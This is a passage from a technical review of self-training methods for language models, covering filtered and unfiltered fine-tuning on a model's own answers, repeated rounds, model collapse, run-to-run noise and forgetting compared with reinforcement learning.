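The strict filter's lead over the loose one also shrinks when the loose filter is more realistic. The strict filter led by 3.0 points when the set of half-right programs excluded fully correct ones. Its lead fell to 1.0 point when Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the loose filter to accept every program that passed at least half of its tests, including the fully correct ones.

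### Rejected correct answers and extra samples

A filter can also reject correct answers. To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues sampled 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs. For one set, they discarded three quarters of each problem's correct programs and drew the same number of training programs from the rest. Accuracy changed by −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.74 to +0.63). Using wrong programs for a quarter of the training set instead lowered accuracy by 1.58 points.

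Rejecting correct answers did almost no harm here because the design kept the number of training programs for each problem constant. In ordinary use, a filter that rejects correct answers can remove a hard question from the training set entirely. If the filter accepts a fraction t of correct answers, p·t replaces p in the coverage formula given earlier. With p = 0.05 and 32 candidates, coverage falls from 81% to 33% if the filter accepts only a quarter of the correct answers.

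In reinforcement learning, rejecting a correct answer does harm because it teaches the model to avoid that answer. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning using a checker with a 25% error rate, where the errors were either false rejections or false acceptances. An accurate checker gave the model's answers during training an average score of 0.61 with false rejections, 0.63 with false acceptances and 0.70 with no errors. Results on test problems showed the same pattern but were too noisy to be conclusive.

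The researchers also tested whether more sampling could make up for a poor filter. They drew either 8 or 32 candidates per problem and selected 900 programs with either the strict filter or the one that accepts half-right programs. Going from 8 to 32 candidates added 1.6 points with the strict filter but only 0.3 points with the loose one, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 candidates beat the loose filter with 32 by 1.8 points. Since the training sets were the same size, the benefit of extra sampling presumably came from covering more problems. However, the loose filter was apparently the same artificial one that rejects fully correct programs, so this is a harsh test of loose filtering.

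These measurements are unusually careful, with many repeated training runs, but they cover a narrow range. The game results come from 25 briefs and one engine, and the precision measurements come from introductory programming problems and a 4-billion-parameter model that started at 20%. The false positives were also ordinary failures by that model. A filter that consistently makes one mistake, such as accepting every program that skips a certain edge case, could teach that mistake more effectively than scattered errors would. Neither experiment tested unrelated skills, so they don't show how precision affects forgetting.

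### Training without a filter

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, obtained large gains from training on unchecked answers. They sampled one answer to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs. These gains don't fit the rule that the gain is always proportional to precision, under which unchecked answers would help only as much as the share that happened to be right.

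The experiments tested six models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems grouped by release date. Version 6 has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and version 5 has 374 older ones. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models usually don't.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Version 6 before | Version 6 after | Gain on version 5 |
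|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% | +3.1 |

All twelve results are gains, though some of the smaller ones could be noise. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's gain of 12.9 points on version 6 is equivalent to solving about 17 more problems. Its pass@5 on the hardest problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model didn't just become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

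Training also changed which sampling temperature worked best, so the researchers used different temperatures for the trained and untrained models. To check whether this difference explained the gains, they tested the untrained models at many temperatures. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at all of them, and its trained version scored 11.8 points above the best of these results. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the lead was only 1.1 points.

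Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the locks and forks described earlier, which the sampling settings affect differently. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For both Qwen3 Instruct models, they raised the temperature to 1.6 and then applied a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8.

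For example, if the right token at a lock has a probability of 99% and ten wrong tokens share the rest, a temperature of 1.6 lowers the right token to 88%. This is still above the 80% cutoff, so the software always picks it. If a fork has three good tokens, at 82%, 12% and 6%, the models' usual temperature of 0.7 raises the first to 92%, and the cutoff removes the others. At 1.6 the first falls to 67%, so the second token also survives, and the software picks it 23% of the time. Training on samples drawn at 1.6 therefore makes the model more certain at the lock and more varied at the fork.

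Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. Before training, usually little more than one token remained after the cutoffs, even at higher temperatures. After training, more tokens remained and their probabilities were more even. Zhang and colleagues also prove that ordinary decoding settings can only remove the model's lowest-ranked tokens and stretch or compress the remaining probabilities by the same rule at every position. Training can change the probabilities differently at each position.

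The experiments lack a control that applies the sampling settings and then the new test settings to the original model's probabilities. Software could do this without any training, and it would be equivalent to using the new model if training had fitted the samples perfectly. The temperature tests applied only one set of settings at a time, so they don't show how much of the gain this procedure would recover.

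A stress test provides the strongest evidence that the answers needn't be correct. Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 with no cutoffs. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into a jumble of languages partway through. A model trained on them still scored 48.1%, up from 42.4%. That score overstates the gain, because it was the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, all scored on the benchmark itself. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model.

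The stress test is hard to reconcile with the idea that cutoffs during sampling are essential. If a model perfectly fitted samples drawn without cutoffs, then at its best test temperature of 0.9 it would behave exactly like the original model at 1.8, given the same cutoffs at test time. So either the original model would also do well at 1.8, or the trained model learned something useful by fitting the samples only partly.

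The method had side effects in smaller models. Both 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on tests of mathematics, general programming and knowledge, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% at writing shell commands and from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same competition, often because training on its own outputs had taught it to answer with a block of code instead of a number.

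### A model that judges its own answers

Lee and Liang, in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also worked without reference answers but kept a filter. The model judges its own candidate answers in three stages. It first guesses the question from the answer and compares the guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally decides whether the answer is completely correct. In the strictest version, it repeats each stage five times, and a candidate must pass all 15 judgments.

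This makes the filter very selective. If the judgments are independent and each accepts 97% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, then 63% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones pass all 15. With p = 0.2, precision would be 97%. But the judgments aren't independent, since one model makes them all, and an error it fails to detect may pass every time. Lee and Liang don't report the filter's actual precision.

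They sampled up to eight answers per question and trained Qwen3-4B on the first accepted one. They did this separately for about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions. As a comparison, they also trained on unfiltered answers, removing only malformed ones. The scores on the final tests, in percent, were:

| Training data | AIME 2026 (math) | HMMT (math) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench 5 | LiveCodeBench 6 |
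|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 8.5 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| Unfiltered | 62.3 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 9.7 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| Strictest filter | 69.3 | 46.0 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 41.9 |

The strictest filter gave better results than no filter on all six tests. The average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The figures in the paper's abstract are twice as large because each adds together the gains on two tests. Unfiltered training lowered scores in programming but raised them in mathematics and science, though by less than filtered training did.

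Lee and Liang also tested the filter without training the model, using it to choose among eight answers to each test question. This raised the AIME score from 59.3% to 68.0%, so the filter picks out correct answers better than chance. Replacing the filter's three stages with a single question about correctness, also repeated five times, reduced the average gain from training in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Training on every accepted answer instead of only the first also reduced it to 4.9 points, perhaps because easy questions then supplied more of the data.

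The effect of strictness is less regular than it appears in the table. With eight candidates, three repetitions of each stage raised the AIME score by 1.7 points, and five repetitions raised it by 10.0. In programming, one candidate and three repetitions worked about as well as eight candidates and five repetitions. With four candidates and no repetition, the scores fell by 0.3 and 2.3 points despite the filter. Differences of a few points between settings are probably noise.

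### Why did unfiltered code help in one case and hurt in the other?

Both papers trained Qwen3 models on their own unchecked programs and tested them on LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues found gains for every model, while Lee and Liang found a loss. The experiments differ in several ways at once, as a comparison of the 4-billion-parameter models shows:

| | Zhang and colleagues, Instruct | Zhang and colleagues, Thinking | Lee and Liang, unfiltered |
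|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B |
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Questions | About 10,000 contest problems | About 10,000 contest problems | About 9,000 mixed programming problems |
| Training steps | 2,500 | 300 | Up to 4,000 |
| Examples per step | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Highest learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
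| Change on version 5 | +11.4 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| Change on version 6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

(The two papers define the versions by slightly different dates, so the test problems don't match exactly.)

The sampling temperature does not explain the loss well. Samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95 are close to what a model would ordinarily write, so it can learn little from them without a filter. That would explain a result near zero better than a loss, and it doesn't explain why the same settings helped in mathematics and science.

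A direct comparison of the settings gave the opposite of what this explanation predicts. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on its own unfiltered answers to MBPP problems for five rounds. With Lee and Liang's temperature and top-p, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. With settings close to those that Zhang and colleagues used for their Instruct models, it fell to 36.0%, although the model kept a wider variety of correct programs. Long and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of 0.8, whereas Zhang and colleagues adjusted the test temperature after training. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, unfiltered training clearly isn't always harmful at a low sampling temperature or useful at a high one.

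How a model produces its candidate answers can matter more than whether they are correct, at least for pass@100. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the models in the table, on five independent, unfiltered answers per problem, sampled with Lee and Liang's temperature and top-p. This changed pass@100 on three programming benchmarks by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. They then showed the model its previous attempts and asked for a different solution each time, but left those attempts out of the training prompts. Training on these answers raised pass@100 by 10.8 to 12.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Adding a correctness filter made relatively little difference, perhaps because there were few wrong answers to remove. About 79% of the model's first attempts were correct in the one test that measured this.

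The same point might explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Unfiltered data have a precision of p, so most of the answers are correct if the questions are easy for the model and wrong if they are hard. Lee and Liang's programming questions included unusual tasks such as code golf, which asks for the shortest possible program. Neither paper reports what share of its unfiltered programs was correct, so nobody can check this explanation from the published results.

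The amount of training may also explain the difference. Of Zhang and colleagues' models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most similar to Lee and Liang's, which also wrote out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sampled from it at an only moderately higher temperature and the same top-p, but they trained it for 300 steps instead of up to 4,000, with half as many examples per step and a quarter of the learning rate. Heavier training could make a model learn the errors in unfiltered programs more thoroughly. It isn't harmful in itself, because Lee and Liang's model improved when they trained it in the same way on filtered programs.

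Chance could also explain some of the difference, since losses of 2.1 and 1.1 points are small and one of the filtered runs did about as badly. But the score on a separate validation set of programming problems also fell, by 1.9 points.

The evidence rules out the claim that unfiltered training always hurts, and the stress test makes it very unlikely that all the benefit comes from correct answers. But it doesn't show that a filter is unnecessary, because Zhang and colleagues had no filtered version for comparison. A filter might have improved their results further, since choosing correct programs and reshaping the model's probabilities are different changes. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on samples drawn for the same problems at high and low temperatures, with and without filtering by unit tests, while keeping the amount of training fixed.

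## Experiments with more samples and repeated rounds

A developer who already has a filter can use more compute by sampling more candidates per question or by running more rounds. Both usually raise accuracy at first, but the gains then shrink. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier methods stopped improving after only three to five rounds.

### The early experiments

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR in 2022 on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. One task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out every column and carry. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR, it solved 89.5% of all the sums, compared with 76.3% for a copy trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps. The model learned sums of one length only after mastering the length below, unless it was given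 hints (the rationalization described earlier), which let it learn several lengths at once.

The other two tasks used questions in ordinary language:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA score nearly matched GPT-3's 73.0%, though GPT-3 was 30 times larger and was trained on final answers. The GSM8K score was still low after more than 36 rounds.

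STaR works poorly where guesses often succeed. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on a share r of questions and guesses among c choices on the rest. The share of kept answers with sound reasoning is then

r / ( r + (1 − r)/c )

With r = 0.2, this is 33% for yes-or-no questions, 56% for questions with five choices, and over 99% when the answer is one of a thousand numbers. Zelikman and colleagues reported that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations, and they left open how to filter them out. Even on CommonsenseQA, some of the kept reasoning only asserted that the chosen answer had the property the question asked for. The method also needs a model with some initial skill. GPT-2, an older model, could not begin to improve with it, even on addition.

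Yuan and colleagues studied the number of samples within a single round. They compared training on only the human solutions in GSM8K with training on those solutions plus the distinct correct answers among 100 candidates per question.

| Model | Human solutions only | With self-output data added | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.19 |
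| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

Accuracy depended more on the number of distinct solutions than on the number of samples. Keeping all the duplicates made training much slower and gave about the same accuracy. New solutions also became harder to find as sampling continued. LLaMA 7B averaged 1.17 distinct solutions per question with one sample, 3.94 with 50 and 5.25 with 100. These counts evidently include the human solution, since one sample can add at most one solution. The first 50 samples added 2.9 new solutions per question, and the next 50 added 1.3.

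The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own solutions, but it reached 57.9% after training on the pooled solutions of all five models. LLaMA 7B reached 49.1% with the same pool. Most of the pooled solutions came from other models, so these results don't test training on a model's own outputs, but they support the idea that the largest model's own solutions lacked variety.

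For ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on the models' own answers to 7,500 MATH problems and, separately, to 2,342 introductory APPS programming problems. They sampled 32 answers per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem, and kept at most ten correct answers for each. On MATH, the larger model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. It scored 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so new samples from an improved model seem slightly more useful than extra samples from the original. But the difference is only 1.6 points, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

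On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the APPS training set is about a third the size of the one for MATH.

Training on the model's own solutions gave better results than training on human ones for both tasks. This could have been because the training data had several model answers per question but only one human answer. To check, the researchers took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved and trained it on one answer per question, using either the human answers or randomly chosen answers of its own. The model's own answers still gave higher accuracy. But the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved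 more of the questions.

PaLM 2-L gained slightly more than PaLM 2-S on MATH (6.3 points compared with 5.9), whereas Yuan and colleagues' largest model gained the least. That model had probably memorized many of the human solutions before it generated samples, but PaLM 2 had not been fine-tuned on them before its first round.

Singh and colleagues left out rationalization because, in preliminary tests, showing the model the correct answer greatly increased the number of solutions with a right result and wrong reasoning. Such solutions can be common even without hints. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on solutions with correct final answers and tested it on difficult geometry problems. They had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning in 195 solutions that reached the right number. It accepted 12, rejected 181 and was unsure about two. About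 12% of the rejections involved details of the diagram that the text didn't fully specify, so the judge may have been too strict in those cases. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked.

### Why the gains shrink

A large share of the kept answers comes from questions that the model can already solve. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. Suppose it attempts 100 such problems 32 times each and succeeds half the time on the 42 intermediate ones. The 40 easy problems then supply 1,280 correct answers, the 42 intermediate ones 672, and the 18 hard ones almost none. About two thirds of the training set therefore comes from problems on which the model has little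 left to learn. Successful training also moves more problems into the easy group, so the model has even less to learn from the next round.

Singh and colleagues' limit of ten answers per problem reduces this imbalance. Their gains were largest on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. DART-Math, a method that Yuxuan Tong and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by drawing more samples for difficult questions. One version keeps sampling until every question has the same number of correct answers, and another collects the most answers for the hardest questions. This takes a lot of compute, because a question with a 1% success rate needs 400 attempts on average to produce four correct answers.

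The available scores don't show how much the sampling rule helps. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 46.6% on MATH after training on 590,000 DART-Math answers and 48.5% after training on 100,000 answers from ordinary rejection sampling. Models other than Llama wrote the answers in both cases, and the two datasets use different questions. Deng and colleagues' method makes more use of problems that had both right and wrong attempts by placing selected wrong attempts before the correct solution, much as *SkillFactory* does. This raised the MATH score from 48.5% to 51.4%.

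The model's correct answers also become more alike. Zeng and colleagues measured this over nine rounds. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the human solutions in MATH, then sampled 32 new candidates per question after every 500 training steps. Accuracy rose more slowly as the rounds went on, and the share of distinct equations among the correct answers fell sharply.

| Training on MATH | pass@1 | pass@32 |
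|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Repeated rounds, checking the final answer | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Repeated rounds, also scoring each step | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% |

All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 problems. The fall in pass@32 from 60.8% to 57.2% would then mean 18 fewer problems solved. Scoring the steps with a second model prevented this fall. Zeng and colleagues think checking only the final answer lets similar solutions dominate.

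Their own method, B-STaR, changes the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold from round to round. Before each round, it tries several settings on 600 training questions and uses those with the highest average balance score:

balance score = min( n′/n*, 1 ) · n′/n

Here n is the number of answers kept for a question, n′ is the number of those that are correct and distinct, and n* is a target for n′. With a target of eight, keeping only eight correct, distinct answers scores 1. Keeping only four scores 0.5, as does keeping 16 answers of which eight are correct and distinct. In the mathematics experiment, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, so sampling was less random while correct answers were scarce and more random once variety was the problem. Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0% on MATH, and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%. With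 Llama 3.1 8B, B-STaR had a smaller advantage, scoring 29.2% compared with 28.2% for ReST-EM, a difference of about five problems.

### New ability or greater reliability?

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, repeated rounds with a final-answer check raised the model's score with one attempt but lowered it with 32. Researchers use such crossovers to investigate whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, so its pass@8 is 34% and its pass@64 is 96%. After training, it solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, so its pass@8 rises to 50% and its pass@64 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

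The test is misleading if guesses often succeed. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 guesses will be right. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used a task where luck plays little part. The model is given two examples of a short text, such as a name or date, before and after a change. It must write a short program that makes the change correctly in both examples and in others it hasn't been shown. Strozzi started with a version of Qwen3-4B already fine-tuned on programs with up to three parts, then trained it for two rounds on its own verified programs.

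| Problems | Model | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (up to three parts) | Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard (up to four parts) | Starting model | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Strozzi ran the training four times, and each time the starting model solved more problems than the trained model when given 64 attempts per problem, by 6 to 15 out of 200. All four comparisons appear to use the same pass@64 measurement of the starting model, so an unusually good result there would have affected all of them. A lower total also doesn't prove that a trained model learned nothing new, because it could have gained a few problems while losing more.

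The gains also shrank between rounds. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easy problems rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9, and on the hard problems by 5.1 and then 2.8. In the first run, the gains on the hard problems had grown from 3.2 points to 3.9, but this pattern disappeared when Strozzi repeated the training.

Meanwhile, the average number of distinct working programs per solved problem in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so more varied training data doesn't guarantee a more varied model. Strozzi also found that a score of zero can be misleading. For some kinds of program, the model solved none of the three to five problems tested, but it solved 5% to 38% of such problems in a larger sample. The game experiment had a similar result when the first model got more attempts.

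In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues tested repeated rounds without an answer key. Their main task was a logic puzzle in which the model must work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Gemma 3 4B wrote several answers and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers then trained the model by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one. The training puzzles in these runs had two or three people.

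| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round with its own judgments | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds | 74.2% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with the answer key | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round with its own judgments, then one with the answer key | 82.4% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

The third round of training probably did not improve the model. Its score of 44.1% is the best of four filter settings, and the other three scored 40.4% to 42.6%, below the model's score after two rounds. By contrast, a round that used the answer key still produced a large gain when it followed a round of self-judged training.

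Accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people roughly doubled, even though the model had trained only on small ones. But Qi and colleagues found that pass@32 stayed largely unchanged while pass@1 rose, which suggests the model had become more reliable at puzzles it could already sometimes solve. Yue and Qu found a similar pattern in geometry, where fine-tuning on filtered solutions raised greedy decoding accuracy on their easier problems from 51.8% to 57.3%, but raised pass@16 only from 89.9% to 90.4%.

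Self-judgment nearly matched the answer key in one case. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it could revise its answers after criticizing them, compared with 53.6% after training with the key. The same procedure did not improve the 1-billion-parameter model, which often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

Other experiments found no crossover. Singh and colleagues reported a higher pass@k after ReST-EM for every k they tested, with the largest gain at k = 1. B-STaR raised pass@32, and training on Fithian and colleagues' more varied answers raised pass@100. Strozzi also cites *ProRL*, in which a model trained with a long reinforcement learning run reportedly solved problems that the original model failed at every number of attempts tried. Repeated filtering therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but developers can avoid this. The results may also depend on the starting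 model. Strozzi and Zeng and colleagues compared their results with models that had already trained on the task, while Singh and colleagues compared theirs with a pretrained model, which may have wasted more of its attempts.

Ability and reliability are also harder to distinguish on long problems. If a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it succeeds about once in eight. No practical pass@k test would detect the original ability, so the improvement would look like a new ability. STaR's addition results fit this description, since practice on short sums made longer ones solvable. After the researchers added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many 9-digit and 10-digit sums, lengths it had not been trained on.

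### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* describing a more severe loss of variety, known as model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on ordinary text, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text alone, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models increasingly produced nonsense. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation, quality fell only slightly.

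Sampling alone can cause the loss. If an answer has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 answers misses it 37% of the time. A model that fits this sample perfectly never gives the missing answer, so no later model can learn it. Now suppose that a share s of each generation's data comes from the original source. The expected probability of the answer is then

next probability = (1 − s) · current probability + s · original probability

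An answer that has disappeared can come back, because the last term is never zero.

Keeping the old data when adding each generation's new data also limits the damage. For example, a model might only estimate an average from n numbers and then generate n new numbers around its estimate. If each generation's estimate uses only the newest numbers, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If it uses all the numbers so far, generation t shifts the estimate by only 1/t of its own sampling error. The expected squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 times its value in the first generation.

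Training on filtered answers differs from Shumailov and colleagues' experiment in that the questions stay the same, the filter removes many errors, and most experiments run for only a few rounds. Yuan and colleagues also kept the human solutions in the training set, and Singh and colleagues returned to the original model before each round of training. Strozzi took neither precaution and trained each round only on that round's programs, so that any collapse would be easy to see. The model didn't collapse after two rounds, although pass@64 fell.

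A correctness filter can't restore a correct method that the model has stopped using, and it keeps errors out of only the parts of a sample that it checks. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures on the addition task, the model's written steps gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving, even though every training example had the right sum.

### Differences between identical runs

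Many of the differences between rounds are only a few points, and chance can produce gaps that size. Yue and Qu ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B with two random seeds, which control details such as the order of the training examples. With one recipe, accuracy on 386 easier geometry problems was 60.1% with the first seed and 55.7% with the second, a difference of 17 problems. With another recipe, accuracy on 184 harder problems was 42.9% and 37.0%, a difference of 11 problems. In a broader set of runs, changing the training or data seed moved scores on the harder problems by 4 to 8 points. Even with the same trained model and greedy decoding, scores could vary by about three points depending on how the software batched the questions.

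If two methods are run m times each and the standard deviation between runs is s, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of s · √(2/m). The two results on the harder problems imply an s of about 4 points, although two runs give only a rough estimate. Detecting a true difference of 2 points at two standard errors would then take about 32 runs of each method, or eight if s were 2 points. Yuan and colleagues' gains of about 5 to 6 points are more convincing because they appeared in four models on a test of 1,319 problems. The 0.9 points that ReST-EM gained in its third round could easily be due to chance.

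## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and fresh sampling

Self-output data become stale as training changes the weights, whereas reinforcement learning samples new answers at every step. Several groups have tested whether using fresh answers matters. Some of their results conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models forgot little after training on answers sampled once.

### Stored answers and fresh answers

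In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The target tasks were IFEval (following checkable instructions), MMLU (answering multiple-choice knowledge questions) and Countdown (combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target). Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training questions. To measure forgetting, they tested each model on MATH, two sets of safety questions and the two target tasks it hadn't been trained on.

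They compared three sources of training answers. For self-output data, the starting model wrote five answers per question and the researchers kept all the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model, supplied another set of correct answers. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, with five new answers per question from the current model. For the two smaller models, the average non-target score fell by these numbers of points:

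| Model | Training answers | After IFEval | After MMLU | After Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Self-output, sampled once | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| | From the 70B model | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Self-output, sampled once | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| | From the 70B model | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

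Training models on their own outputs caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning in every case. When the training task was MMLU, both models forgot slightly more after training on their own answers than after training on the 70B model's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on familiar wording helps a model keep its other skills.

For the larger models, the paper gives exact figures for the 70B model's answers and for two reinforcement learning algorithms. Each cell below shows the gain on the target task, then the drop on the other tasks, in points.

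| Model | Target task | 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

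REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, here amounts to filtered fine-tuning with new samples at every step. It caused nearly as little forgetting as GRPO, but the models improved much less on Countdown. This suggests that the low forgetting comes from fresh samples and much of GRPO's gain from its use of wrong answers. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

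Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also tried sampling once per epoch (one pass through the training questions). They trained both Qwen models this way on IFEval and MMLU until accuracy matched that of the models trained on the 70B model's answers. Forgetting was mild or absent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers generated during a reinforcement learning run also caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

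In the first epoch, sampling once and sampling every epoch both train on answers from the starting model, so their results should differ only by chance and by details such as the learning-rate schedule. The runs that sampled once lasted just two epochs, so most of their extra forgetting should have appeared in the second, when the model trained on the same answers again. Testing the models after each epoch would show whether staleness or repetition caused the extra forgetting.

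Some of the loss is probably a change in response style, as in the earlier experiments. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat responses with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown, and none after training on the 70B model's Countdown answers. Since it won none, the model trained on those answers had probably started to respond to ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles.

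### A simulation with two peaks

These results seem to contradict the theory about the two directions of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse direction, which more readily lets a model drop some of its good answers, so one might expect it to cause more forgetting.

Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation in which each answer is a single number. The ideal distribution has two bell-shaped peaks, one for old knowledge, centered at −3 with 75% of the probability, and one for the new task, centered at 3.5 with 25%. They measured learning as the increase in the model's overlap with the new peak, and forgetting as the decrease in its overlap with the old one. Supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from the new peak, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model.

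A model with only one peak has to move away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. When the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under fine-tuning and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, as the usual theory predicts.

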